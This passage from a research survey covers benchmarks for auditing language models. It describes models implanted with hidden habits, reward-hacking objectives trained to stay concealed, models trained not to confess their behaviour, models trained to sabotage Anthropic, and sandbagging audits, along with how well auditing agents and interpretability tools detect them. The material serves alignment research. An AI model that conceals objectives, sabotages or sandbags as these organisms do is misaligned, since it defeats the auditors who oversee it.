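The hardest models came from knowledge distillation. Szablewski and colleagues had each trained model, the teacher, answer questions on its habit's topic, then trained a fresh copy of the other base model, the student, on those answers. Using a different base model avoids an effect in which related models pass on habits through seemingly unrelated data. They also distilled from models that showed the habit only because of an instruction in the prompt, for a total of 96 students. They left nine students out of the results, one because its answers were incoherent and eight because their teachers' habits were too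 easy to spot in ordinary output.

A blinded investigator using activation oracles identified the habit in 41.1% of attempts on the trained models and 16.3% of attempts on their students, although teachers and students showed the habit about equally often.

| Models | Habit identified with activation oracles |
|---|---|
| Students of teachers trained on transcripts | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
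| Integrated preference training, no distillation | 10.8% |
| Students of teachers fine-tuned on preference pairs | 6.0% |
| Students of integrated teachers | 4.8% |

The last two figures may be close to zero in practice, since the judge for one habit wrongly accepted up to 6.4% of middle-layer answers from models with a different habit, though none at a later layer. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that students may be hard to read because they learn from answers in the teacher's usual style and never see the oddly written data that taught the teacher.

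Szablewski and colleagues found that mixing in unrelated data did not reliably hide a habit. In eight comparisons with activation oracles on OLMo models, it lowered accuracy substantially in two, raised it substantially in two and made little difference in four. This fits poorly with Minder and colleagues' finding that the trace weakened considerably with only a tenth as much web text as synthetic text, since Szablewski and colleagues mixed the two kinds of data in equal amounts. One possible explanation is that Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until mixed and unmixed models showed their habits equally often, which Minder and colleagues did not do.

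Submarine models trained on newly generated data were harder to read than the originals, and changing the base model sometimes changed which method's models were easiest to read. Changing the order of the training data had little effect, so the differences between methods are probably not random. However, this test covered only the cake models, whose habit was hard to read anyway, so scores had less room to vary.

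Nearly all the strong results also required the original model for comparison. At the last layer, the logit-lens score fell from 0.687 to 0.00001 when the team applied the lens to the fine-tuned model alone. Developers can compare their own checkpoints, but an outside auditor may not have access to the original model.

### Side effects of implanting

Models that match in the planted habit can still differ in other ways. Arcadia Alignment's June 2026 forum post *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports tests of several public sets of model organisms, including AuditBench, a collection of models with hidden habits. Most did well on a general-knowledge test, but they followed instructions less reliably and chose less coherently between options than the original models.

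Some models also repeated their training data unprompted. AuditBench's training documents describe a fictional AI system called PRISM-4. In a sample of 18,584 completions from fine-tuned versions of Qwen 14B, 15.2% mentioned the system or its fictional developer. The team judged 41% of a sample of these mentions to be unrelated to the prompt, and about half of those stated the hidden habit as fact. Someone reading 100 completions could therefore expect to see the habit stated about three times, without using any interpretability tool.

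Commenters disputed how much damage the post shows. One of AuditBench's developers pointed out that they had trained the Qwen models without reasoning, which probably explains the broken reasoning that Arcadia Alignment observed, and that their main results came from Llama models. Another commenter argued that a model trained to be poetic or flattering should be expected to follow precise instructions less well, but agreed that the habits were too obvious for testing auditors. The leaks are stronger evidence because they reveal the answer.

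Fine-tuning on false documents can also make a model worse at telling real things from invented ones. Sutradhar and Roger asked their models whether various people, places and things were real or fictional. Models fine-tuned on a single false fact became worse at this, while the model trained to accept facts from its prompt kept most of its ability.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose checking a model organism for such damage before using it as a test. They measure the implanted behaviour, general knowledge, the quality of ordinary conversation, whether a judge can tell the model's reasoning from the original's, and whether activation differences reveal the training topic. They retrained 80 of Zhong and colleagues' decision-tree models on the same hidden rules, using preference pairs. The released models had scored 47% on natural reasoning, where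 100% means indistinguishable from the original. Retraining recovered much of the loss. The logit lens improved most on the models whose knowledge and conversation improved most. Among 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, it also worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76).

Side effects of fine-tuning can distort a test. A trace of the training topic makes a planted habit easier to find, while general damage to the model may make it harder to find. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

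Wang and colleagues also built models with biases in medical reasoning, such as recommending low doses for Asian patients. Based on these models, they recommend DPO over supervised training on example answers, since DPO preserved more medical knowledge for all three biases they tried. They also recommend against mixing in chat data without a specific reason. In their experiments, the chat data gave the models' reasoning its own style, such as frequent bullet points, and fine-tuning had left almost no trace in the activations for the chat data to remove. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible, but their models learned from long documents on one topic, while Wang and colleagues' models learned only which answer to choose.

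The third recommendation is to move the finished model's weights part of the way back to the original's:

*W* = (1 − *q*)*W*(original) + *qW*(fine-tuned).

In one example, an age bias was as strong at *q* = 0.8 as at *q* = 1 and fell below the team's threshold only at *q* = 0.6 or lower. Medical accuracy and the naturalness of the model's reasoning improved as *q* fell.

These checks do not predict in any simple way how easy a model is to audit. The Jacobian lens revealed more about the race bias in models with better medical accuracy, but less about the gender bias in models that were better at conversation. The best predictor of audit success without white-box tools was how often the model mentioned the bias in its own reasoning (rank correlation 0.79).

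### What one score measures

A score on one implanted model reflects both the tool and the implant, with no way to separate their effects. In the submarine table, the tool, the base model and the habit stay the same, but the score ranges from 0.034 to 0.687. The logit lens would look strong if tested only on the model trained on transcripts, but weak if tested only on the integrated model.

Comparing two tools on the same model controls for differences between implants, but the better tool may change from one model to another. When Wang and colleagues gave an auditing agent three white-box tools, all three helped it find the race bias. On the age bias, one of the tools, steering the model towards honesty, lowered the agent's average grade by 0.21 on a five-point scale.

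A fair test needs several models implanted with each habit, matched for how often they show it. Szablewski and colleagues recommend varying the training method, the data and the base model, and including students distilled from teachers trained with DPO. Integrated training takes about four hours on four high-end GPUs and requires the original training data, which most developers don't publish. Fine-tuning a teacher takes about half an hour on a single GPU, and distilling it into a student gives a test at least as hard as integrated training does.

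## Blind contests to find a planted behaviour

People who plant a behaviour in a model can't easily judge whether a tool would reveal it to someone else. They know which prompts bring the behaviour out, and they will notice a telltale word like "submarine" even deep in a noisy list from the logit lens. A blind contest, which AI safety researchers call an auditing game, removes this advantage by having one team plant a behaviour and another team, which knows nothing about the training, try to find it.

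The planting team first checks that the model shows the behaviour and writes a description of it. The searching team then receives the model with an agreed level of access, which can range from a chat window to the weights and training data. It submits its findings by a deadline, before anyone reveals the answer, because auditors who know the answer may wrongly remember having noticed signs of it. A judge then compares the findings with the description.

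The judge needs rules, preferably written before the search begins. Suppose the planted behaviour is mentioning submarines in answers about war, and a team reports that the model talks too much about military technology. A lenient judge would count this as a win, but a strict one would not. A team also has a better chance if it can submit ten findings instead of one. And if every model has a planted behaviour, teams never have to consider that a model might have none.

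### Two small networks with secret labels

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, ran an early public contest in 2023. He trained two small networks on labels he had made with secret rules, published the networks, and asked readers to recover the rules. He argued in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that much of the field's progress had come from cherry-picked models and tasks, so he wanted problems that the solvers had not chosen.

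The first network sorted images of handwritten digits into two classes. To label them, Casper picked one image, a handwritten 1, and measured how far every other image was from it by adding up the differences between pixels. Images at a small or large distance got the label 1, and images in between got 0.

Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved this challenge and explained their solution in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* (2023). They found that, of the 200 neurons in the network's last hidden layer, 48 responded to images resembling the 1, 31 responded to images resembling its negative, and the other 121 did nothing. The network gave the label 1 if either group responded strongly. They described the labelling rule with a score, the sum of *x*(*c* − ½) over all pixels, where *x* is the brightness of a pixel in the image and *c* is its brightness in the chosen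 1. Images with a middling score got the label 0. This rule agreed with the network on 96.2% of images.

Their rule does not mention distance, but it is nearly the same as Casper's. If every pixel of the chosen image is either 0 or 1, and *x* lies between 0 and 1, then

Σ|*x* − *c*| = Σ*c* − 2 Σ*x*(*c* − ½).

The distance is a fixed number minus twice the score, so a middle range of scores corresponds to a middle range of distances. The match is approximate because the real image has some grey pixels. Casper accepted the answer.

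The solvers also tested their account of the mechanism. They replaced all the neurons' activations at once, giving each neuron its value from another image on which, by their account, it should behave the same way. The network's answers stayed the same 93% to 94% of the time.

However, one of Casper's hints in this contest was the chosen image itself. Another participant used it to find the rule by playing with the network, without any interpretability work, and Casper later regretted giving the hint. He is confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without it. They had already seen shapes like a 1 and its negative in the neurons, but they used the hint as the exact template, so the contest does not show whether the tools alone would have identified the image.

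The second network was a one-layer transformer that took two whole numbers, *x* and *y*, from 0 to 112, and answered 0 or 1. Casper's rule starts from a total of zero and changes it in four steps:

- Add 3 if *x*² < 200√*y*.
- Subtract 2 if *y*² < 600√*x*.
- Round *x*^1.5 down, take the remainder after dividing by 8, subtract 5, and add the result.
- Add 5.5 if *y* < 133 − *x* and the total is below −3.

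The label is 1 if the total is zero or more. For *x* = 30, the third step contributes −1, because 30^1.5 is about 164.3 and 164 leaves a remainder of 4. For *y* = 20, the first condition just fails (900 is more than 894) and the second holds, so the total is −3 and the label is 0. For *y* = 21, the first condition holds and the label is 1.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn worked out much of the network's mechanism but not this rule. In their post on the second challenge, they show that the network combines a learned vector for *x* with one for *y*, measures the result along two directions, and outputs 1 when both measurements are high enough. When they swapped activations in every way that this account allows, the network kept about 94% of its performance. They found no trace of the formula, even though the network was right on 98.6% of all pairs. They concluded that it had mostly memorised the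 labels of its training pairs and filled in the rest from neighbouring pairs, and that nobody could feasibly recover the rule from it.

Casper declared the second challenge solved, with a qualification. He thought the result counted against microscope AI, since researchers may understand a network very well without learning anything useful about its subject. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn didn't consider it a loss, because they wanted to know what the network does. They had recovered the mechanism-level truth, and the network probably didn't contain the task-level truth.

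A third researcher later disputed part of this. *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge 2* points out that for any fixed *x*, the labels follow one of six patterns as *y* grows, such as all 0, or 0 then 1. It argues that the network learns which pattern belongs to each *x* and roughly where the labels switch. Four of the 1,024 neurons, chosen for the purpose, were enough to match 98.7% of the network's answers. The network's activations determined *x* perfectly but *y* only 78% of the time. This would explain why its mistakes cluster where the labels switch, which the earlier solution had not explained.

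This analysis was not blind, because Casper had already published the rule, and the researcher drew the rule's curves over the neuron plots to interpret them. The researcher also had not tested the explanation independently. The two accounts may be compatible, since a network could learn the patterns and memorise the switching points.

### A network that checks a password

The trading firm Jane Street set a puzzle with a neural network that its staff had written by hand. The firm published all the weights and an example input, the text "vegetable dog", which gives the output 0, as almost every other input does. Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes how a university student named Alex solved the puzzle.

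Alex saw that all the weights were whole numbers, so nobody had trained this network. He worked out the last two layers first. They receive 16 whole numbers and compare each one, *v*, with a fixed target *t* by computing

ReLU(*v* − *t* − 1) − 2 ReLU(*v* − *t*) + ReLU(*v* − *t* + 1).

This is 1 if *v* equals *t* and 0 for any other whole number. The final neuron adds the 16 results and subtracts 15, so it outputs 1 only when all 16 numbers match their targets.

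This check came after about 2,500 layers of weights. Alex merged neurons that only copied or duplicated others, which reduced the problem from about 2 million neurons to 75,000. He then ran automated searches for an input that met all the constraints, but never found one.

Alex made progress by reasoning that a designer who wanted a solvable puzzle that a search program could not crack would probably choose a function that is hard to reverse. The layer sizes followed a pattern that repeated 32 times, and many hash functions, which turn any text into a short code, work in 32 blocks. He computed several common hashes of a text with separate programs and compared them with the numbers reaching the last layers, and the MD5 hash matched.

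The network therefore computes the MD5 hash of its input and checks whether the hash equals a stored value. Jane Street had left small hints that the right input was two lowercase English words with a space between them. Alex had already tried combinations of the 10,000 most common words, and he found the answer with a longer word list.

He also found a bug that Jane Street didn't know about. For inputs longer than 32 characters, the network gave the wrong hash because an early part of it stored the length of the text incorrectly. The designers had chosen every weight by hand, but their description of the network was still wrong for these inputs.

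Alex's decisive step also depended on knowing that a person had made the network for someone to solve, whereas the knowledge in an ordinary trained model isn't designed to be found.

### A hidden objective in a language model

In 2025, Marks and colleagues moved the contest to a language model in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They planted the objective of reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the scoring used to train a model instead of doing what people wanted. They also trained the model to conceal this objective. Three of four blinded human teams detected it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

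An objective is harder to identify than a single habit because an auditor sees only its symptoms. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an investigation in which an AI agent used interpretability tools and came to suspect that a model recommended bottled water too often. When the agent asked for travel advice about Switzerland, the model suggested packing bottled water. To win Marks and colleagues' game, an auditor has to infer the hidden objective from evidence like this.

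Three of the four teams succeeded, but four teams are too few to estimate precisely how often such an audit would work. If all teams had the same chance of success, a 95% confidence interval for that chance would run from about 19% to 99%. Anthropic wanted more repetitions, but auditors who have learned the answer cannot repeat the audit, and there are too few experts to recruit new ones for each test. Its researchers therefore built AI agents that can start the same audit afresh as often as needed.

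A single agent with chat, interpretability tools and training-data search found the planted objective 13% of the time. Agents often fixed on an early idea and stopped considering others. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. If the runs were independent and the pooling step always selected a correct answer when there was one, four runs would be enough to reach 43%. So either the agents tended to miss the objective for the same reasons, or the pooling step often failed to select a correct finding.

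Interpretability tools and searches of the training data were the most important for winning, but an outside auditor without the data could not run those searches. Anthropic also developed its agents on the same game it used to test them, so they may do worse on a new model.

### Fifty-six models and an AI investigator

AuditBench applies this approach to many models. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They implanted each one in Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, with synthetic documents and with transcripts.

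Many of these models revealed their behaviour when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, before any countermeasure, the document-trained models stated it in about 51% of answers to a set of test prompts, and the transcript-trained ones in about 9%. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods. The first was supervised training on answers from which another model had removed the confession. The second, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, and it lowered the rates further. Two implant methods and two kinds of secrecy training for each of 14 behaviours give 56 models.

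The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can chat with the model under investigation, and in most runs it has one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits ten predictions, and another language model judges whether any describes the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, about 11,600 runs in total.

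Three of the black-box tools change how the agent samples text. Prefilling lets the agent write the beginning of the model's answer, user sampling has the model write the user's next message, and text completion has the model continue plain text outside any conversation. Each also has a scaffolded version, in which a second language model writes up to 100 varied prompts and the agent receives all the results at once. Petri, another auditing program, supplies summaries of conversations it has already held with the model.

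| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| User sampling, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Any of these three tools without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

Some of the successes with chat alone are lucky guesses. The planted behaviours include flattery, deference and self-promotion, so an agent with no evidence could name one by listing ten common failings. Comparing success rates between tools removes much of this effect, but the scaffolded tools also send the model many more questions.

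Most of their gain came from the document-trained models. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on those with supervised secrecy training and 82.6% on those with KTO. Its overall average was 58.0%, which implies a success rate of only about 31% on transcript-trained models. Text completion resembles the way the document-trained models learned their behaviour, so it may just be drawing out the training data.

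The five white-box tools were two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and activation oracles. Their average effect depended on how the team had trained the model.

| Implant method | Secrecy training | Average change from chat alone, white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Supervised | +6.7 points |
| Transcripts | Supervised | less than 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
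| Transcripts | KTO | −3.8 points |

Steering towards honesty did badly everywhere. In the first row, it was 11 points worse than chat alone, so the other four tools must have added about 11 points on average. Activation oracles and steering based on prefilled answers did best. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders added little overall, although the autoencoders helped in some cases. For example, one document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and 15 with scaffolded text completion.

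The white-box tools may look better here than they would on new models. Sheshadri and colleagues adjusted settings such as the steering strength and the autoencoder's filter on 12 of the 56 models, all with supervised secrecy training. The tools did better than chat only on document-trained models with that same kind of secrecy training. The model sceptical of regulation was one of the 12, so the tool that helped to find its planted behaviour had been tuned partly on that model.

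### When the evidence does not help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. In one test, a judge who knew the planted behaviour decided whether each piece of a tool's output gave strong evidence of that behaviour. Some tools that did well without the agent did not help the agent, which the team calls the tool-to-agent gap.

The agent never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. With this plain version, it succeeded in only about 15% of runs on behaviours in document-trained models that the scaffolded version reliably revealed. When it could prefill answers, it often chose openings that the model would probably have written anyway.

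A tool can also distract the agent. With Petri's summaries, the agent identified the habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone. But it found the concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 with chat alone, because it followed up Petri's suspicions and asked fewer questions of its own. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated.

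In other cases, the agent had the evidence but didn't understand it. One model answered impossible programming problems with code that only produced the expected test results. The autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Another model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent took it for flattery.

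A judge who knows the answer would recognise these clues, so tests with such a judge overestimate how much a tool helps an auditor. The size of the gap also depends on the agent, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents may need less scaffolding.

### Few teams, leaked answers and no second attempt

A human contest yields one result per team. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that their contest, with one searching team and ten models, cannot support statistical guarantees. AI investigators make contests easy to repeat, but 16 runs on one model are not 16 independent tests of a tool. AuditBench has only 14 behaviours, and nearly all its main results come from one base model and one investigator.

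The answers can also leak before or during the search. Casper's hint gave away the image, and document-trained models often continue plain text with material from their training documents. Mistakes can also cause leaks. In the first version of AuditBench, a bug put user messages among the answers that the KTO models were supposed to imitate, in about 11% of the training pairs. These models sometimes ended their answers by inventing the user's next message. Sheshadri and colleagues found this in about a fifth of the transcripts they examined, nearly all of them from KTO models. The user-sampling tool elicits similar text on purpose, so the bug may have given the agent some of the same clues without the tool. The team corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated all its experiments.

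Once the organisers publish the answers, human auditors can no longer take part blind, and later AI investigators may have been trained on the answers. Marks and colleagues' objective, Casper's rules and AuditBench's 14 behaviours are all public. Future contests will need new planted behaviours that investigators cannot learn about beforehand.

AuditBench also cannot measure false alarms. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, and an agent is not penalised for the nine wrong predictions in a successful list. The base model has its own quirks, and an agent that reports one of them gets no credit. A contest can measure false alarms by including normal models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, by Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, describes a January 2026 test in which a person working with an auditing agent identified three models that the team had trained to sabotage Anthropic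 and flagged neither of two normal ones. The saboteurs were not trained to hide what they did, so they were much easier to catch than AuditBench's models.

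## Randomly drawn hidden rules and the comparison with simply asking the model

An auditor can guess some planted behaviours, such as flattering users, without examining the model, and organisers cannot reuse a behaviour in a blind contest after publishing it. Drawing the hidden rule at random avoids both problems. For example, a program might pick three of ten facts about a car and randomly assign "yes" or "no" to each combination of them. Nobody can know this rule beforehand, and good judgement about cars does not help in guessing it. Investigators can also average a tool's score over hundreds of random rules, so that the score does not depend on one rule that happens to suit the tool.

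### Generated functions and an AI analyst

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023), an early test of this kind, had the analyst study programs instead of trained models. It includes more than 2,000 functions, of which 1,000 are on numbers, 1,000 on strings of letters, and the rest on topics and facts. For example, one function might reverse a word and then replace a letter, and another might map countries to their capitals but return "undefined" for countries in South America.

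The analyst was a language model that could run each function on inputs of its choice, form a hypothesis and test it on further inputs. The researchers scored its final description in one of three ways:

- For numeric functions, they ran the analyst's code on inputs from −128 to 128 and accepted it if the mean squared error was less than a tenth of the function's own mean square.
- For string functions, the code had to match the function's output exactly on test inputs.
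- For descriptions in words, a second language model saw three input–output pairs and had to pick the one that fitted the description. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

GPT-4 was the best of the four models tested. Its code passed for 33% of the numeric functions and 23% of the string functions, but its descriptions of the string functions scored 82% on the picking test, where a vague description can be enough to rule out two unrelated pairs. Overall, the best analyst failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately.

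These figures are out of date as a measure of language models, but the scoring problems remain. For example, if the values of |*x*| between 20 and 30 are replaced by the function's average, 64, an analyst who reports |*x*| and misses the altered interval has a relative error of about 1%, far below the 10% limit. Schwettmann and colleagues also found that the descriptions captured a function's overall behaviour but missed local details.

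The analyst's choice of inputs also affected its score. For functions that respond to a topic, GPT-4 scored 56% when it chose every input itself and 89% when it started from ten supplied examples. When choosing for itself, it often started with simple words such as "apple" or "dog", which give no information about a function that responds to spiders. Two of the ten supplied examples came from the right topic, so part of the gain came from that hint.

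FIND tests how well an analyst can experiment. It is of little use for testing tools that read activations, because most of its functions are ordinary programs, and the functions on topics and facts come from a language model that follows a rule in its prompt.

### Random trees in the weights of 720 models

Zhong and colleagues built Pando to test tools that extract knowledge from models. They trained the hidden rules into the models' weights because, if the rules were in the prompt, a tool could succeed by reading it.

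Each model makes one of three kinds of decision: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request breaks a safety policy. Its input has ten fields, five that are numbers and five that have two possible values. To draw a rule of depth *d*, a program picks *d* of the ten fields and builds a tree in which every path tests all *d* of them. It then assigns answers to the endpoints at random, within the limits on balance. There are 20 models for each combination of four depths, three kinds of decision and three ways of training the model to explain itself, which makes 720 models, each with its own tree.

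Random answers can make a tree simpler than it looks. A tree of depth 2 has four endpoints, and the balance requirement makes two "yes" and two "no", which allows six arrangements. In two of them, the answer depends only on the first field. In two others, it depends only on the second, as long as both branches split that field at the same point. In the last two, the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two conditions holds, so neither field predicts anything alone.

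Wang and colleagues checked 80 of the car models and found that a single field reproduced the rule for 10 of 20 trees of depth 2 and 2 of 20 trees of depth 3. These differences in simplicity explained why analysts did better on models that had kept more general ability, even when the analyst saw only ten of the model's answers and could not have benefited from that ability. Simple rules are easier to find, and training them into a model does less damage to its general ability. The correlation disappeared once Wang and colleagues controlled for the simplicity of the rule.

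The three ways of training differ in what the model learns to write after its decision:

- Some models learned only to answer yes or no.
- Some also learned to give the true reason, such as low oversight and a risk score above 70.
- Some learned to make the right decision but give a false reason, taken from a second random tree that uses none of the same fields.

The researchers asked a model for its reasons by starting its reply with the answer it had given and the word "because", then letting it continue for ten tokens.

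### What the analysts gained

The table gives the share of a model's decisions that an analyst predicted correctly after seeing ten of its other decisions, averaged over 240 models per column. Relevance patching (RelP) and plain gradients both estimate how much each field influenced an answer. Circuit tracing builds a graph of the features that connect the input to the answer.

| Besides ten examples, the analyst had | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
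|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Only the two gradient methods helped in every column. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing did not reliably help, and circuit tracing was slightly worse than using no method in two of the three columns.

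Even asking a truthful model did not bring accuracy close to 100%. One likely reason is that each explanation covers only the path that one input takes through the tree. A tree of depth 4 has sixteen endpoints, and ten random inputs reach fewer than eight of them on average.

False explanations lowered the analyst's score by about two points. It named fields from the false rule somewhat more often than chance (21.8% versus 15.2%), but it must have largely discounted the explanations, probably because the ten examples often contradicted them.

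The gain from RelP depended on how difficult the rule was. For models trained without explanations, it was 2 points at depth 1, where examples alone gave 94%, and more than 6 points at depths 2 and 3. At depth 4, every method scored between 57% and 61%, not far above guessing. With three examples instead of ten, RelP's lead over examples alone grew to about 10 points.

RelP was much better at showing which fields the rule uses. The analyst with RelP got an F1 score of 78% for naming the right fields, compared with 62% for the analyst with examples alone. But an analyst who knows the three fields of a depth-3 tree still has to work out its eight endpoints, and the thresholds for any numeric fields, from ten examples.

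A few models would not have been enough to show these differences. Wang and colleagues ran the same RelP analyst five times on one depth-3 model. It proposed a different rule nearly every time, never the true one, and its accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%. On a depth-1 model, all five runs were right.

Better prompting made little difference. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code, an AI coding agent, spend about 25 hours trying to improve the analyst. The best of the 78 variants it tested beat RelP by only one or two points, mostly within the margin of error. Adding features from sparse autoencoders, attention weights and other signals did not help.

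### What each tool picks up

To find out why most tools failed, Zhong and colleagues turned each tool's output into a score for each field. For the gradient methods, they used the total influence of the words in the field. For the logit lens, they used the lens's score for the field's name, and for sparse autoencoders, the activation of features whose descriptions mention the field. Using the five two-valued fields of 80 car models, they measured how much of the variation in these scores came from the field's identity, its value in that input, and whether the model's rule uses it. Each column in the table shows how much variation that factor explains beyond the factors in earlier columns.

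| Tool | Which field | Its value | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradients | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder, distinctive features | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder, features chosen by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

RelP gave colour an average score of 10.0 in models whose rule uses colour and 1.8 in the others. The logit lens gave price about −0.9 when the rule used price and −1.7 when it did not, and it gave brand −9.5 when the rule used brand and −9.9 when it did not. An analyst who trusted the logit lens scores would conclude that price matters more than brand, whatever the rule. Zhong and colleagues describe this as the difference between how a model represents the task and how it computes the decision.

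The poor result for sparse autoencoders depends partly on the descriptions of their features. A feature that tracks colour but has a vague label would add nothing to the score for colour. The autoencoders had also learned their features from the original Gemma model, before anyone trained the rules into it. Zhong and colleagues mixed in ordinary text and conversations while training in the rules, to preserve the original representations, but this did not help.

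The test also favours methods that trace an answer back to the input, because every field that matters appears in the input as words. A model might instead base its decision on something the text only implies, such as whether the buyer is in a hurry, which would leave no single word for the gradient to identify. Zhong and colleagues list such rules as a next step.

### A limit on what a tool can add

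Zhong and colleagues use the term "elicitation confounder" for cases where a white-box tool is mistakenly credited with knowledge that questioning the model would have revealed. On the truthful models, RelP gave an uplift of 6.4 points, while asking the model directly gave 8.8. The same risk arises in AuditBench, where Sheshadri and colleagues had the most success with black-box tools.

Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on the uplift. Let *D* be the ten questions and answers, *V* the model's explanation, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new input and *Y* the model's answer to it. Let Acc\* be the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the given information. Then

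0 ≤ Acc\*(*D*, *V*, *W*) − Acc\*(*D*, *V*) ≤ √( ½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*) ).

*I* is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already knows the examples, the explanation and the new input. Its unit here is the nat. Learning the result of a fair coin toss provides about 0.69 nats.

The lower limit holds because a predictor can always ignore the tool. For the upper limit, suppose the predictor assigns probability η to the answer "yes". It guesses the likelier answer and is right with probability ½ + |η − ½|. The tool changes η, and average accuracy can rise by at most the average size of that change. Pinsker's inequality limits the size of each change to the square root of half the information gained, and averaging over all cases gives the formula.

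If a tool provides 0.02 nats, the uplift is at most √(½ × 0.02) = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. A tool can nearly reach this limit. Suppose the examples leave the answer at 50/50, and the tool's output moves the probability of "yes" to 60% or 40%, equally often. The tool then provides 0.0201 nats and raises the predictor's accuracy from 50% to 60%.

A tool can also add information without giving any uplift. Suppose the examples already make "yes" 80% likely, and the tool raises this to 90% in some cases and lowers it to 70% in others. The tool provides about 0.032 nats, which allows an uplift of up to 12.7 points, but accuracy stays at 80% because the best guess is still "yes" in every case. If the explanation already reveals everything that the tool could, both *I* and the uplift are zero.

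The limit applies to ideal predictors, and real analysts can gain more from a tool than the limit allows. For example, a tool that only points out a pattern already in the ten examples adds nothing for a perfect reasoner, but it can help a language model that missed the pattern.

One of Pando's baselines, which uses neither a language model nor model internals, suggests that this happened to some extent. It samples 200,000 decision trees, discards those that contradict the ten examples, and predicts each new input by a vote among the rest. It scored 77.1% on models without explanations, 76.3% on those with truthful explanations, and 78.5% on those with false ones, where RelP scored practically the same (78.7%). The baseline had an advantage, though, because it was built with the information that every rule was a decision tree, which GPT-5.1 did not have. An analyst with both RelP and this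 information might have scored higher than either.

### Worlds with altered laws

Pando's analysts could not choose their questions. Several newer benchmarks test that skill by putting an AI agent in an artificial world where it must find the hidden rules by experiment. The rules are in a simulator's code, not in a trained network whose activations the agent could read. A high score would therefore be evidence of a good analyst, which a testbed for interpretability tools also needs, but not of a good tool.

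*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) contains 22 worlds with unusual physics, such as gravity that varies with distance in an altered way, forces that reverse over time, and particles that the agent cannot see. The agent releases test particles, receives noisy records of their paths, and submits an explanation and a program that predicts motion. It passes if its predictions are accurate and a judge finds that the explanation matches an expert's description. The strongest of eleven models passed about half of the worlds and consistently failed where it had to infer something hidden. The model with the most accurate predictions did not give the best explanations, much as the most accurate orbit network did not represent forces best.

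Earlier benchmarks stay closer to known physics. Wiemann and colleagues describe NewtonBench, which has 324 tasks based on altered versions of familiar laws. *PhysGym* (2025) controls how much prior knowledge the wording of a problem reveals, which helps separate discovery from recall. For games, *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) mentions ARC-AGI-3, where agents explore unfamiliar visual environments and must work towards a goal.

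In these physics benchmarks, the agent knows there is a law to find. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed this hint in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* They placed agents in a simulated room with balls and boxes, told them to explore freely, and altered one law in each of 14 scenes. In one scene, two balls rise when they come close together. A discovery counted only if the agent reported the law correctly and its experiments supported the claim.

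GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 16.7% of runs and the other eleven models in none. Nearly all of Astra's reports had good evidence, but most described the law incompletely. Claude Opus 5 identified the law in 16.7% of runs, but none of its reports had enough evidence to count. When Yang and colleagues told Astra that laws might be altered and gave it a clue about each scene, its success rate rose to 28.6%.

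They also included a scene with ordinary physics to measure false alarms. The judge rejected 36.1% of the reports on this scene because they claimed an altered law or gave an unsupported explanation of normal behaviour. After a ball travelled further on a grey floor tile, one model concluded that the tile had less friction, but the ball had already been moving before each push.

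## Discoveries made after a model's training cutoff

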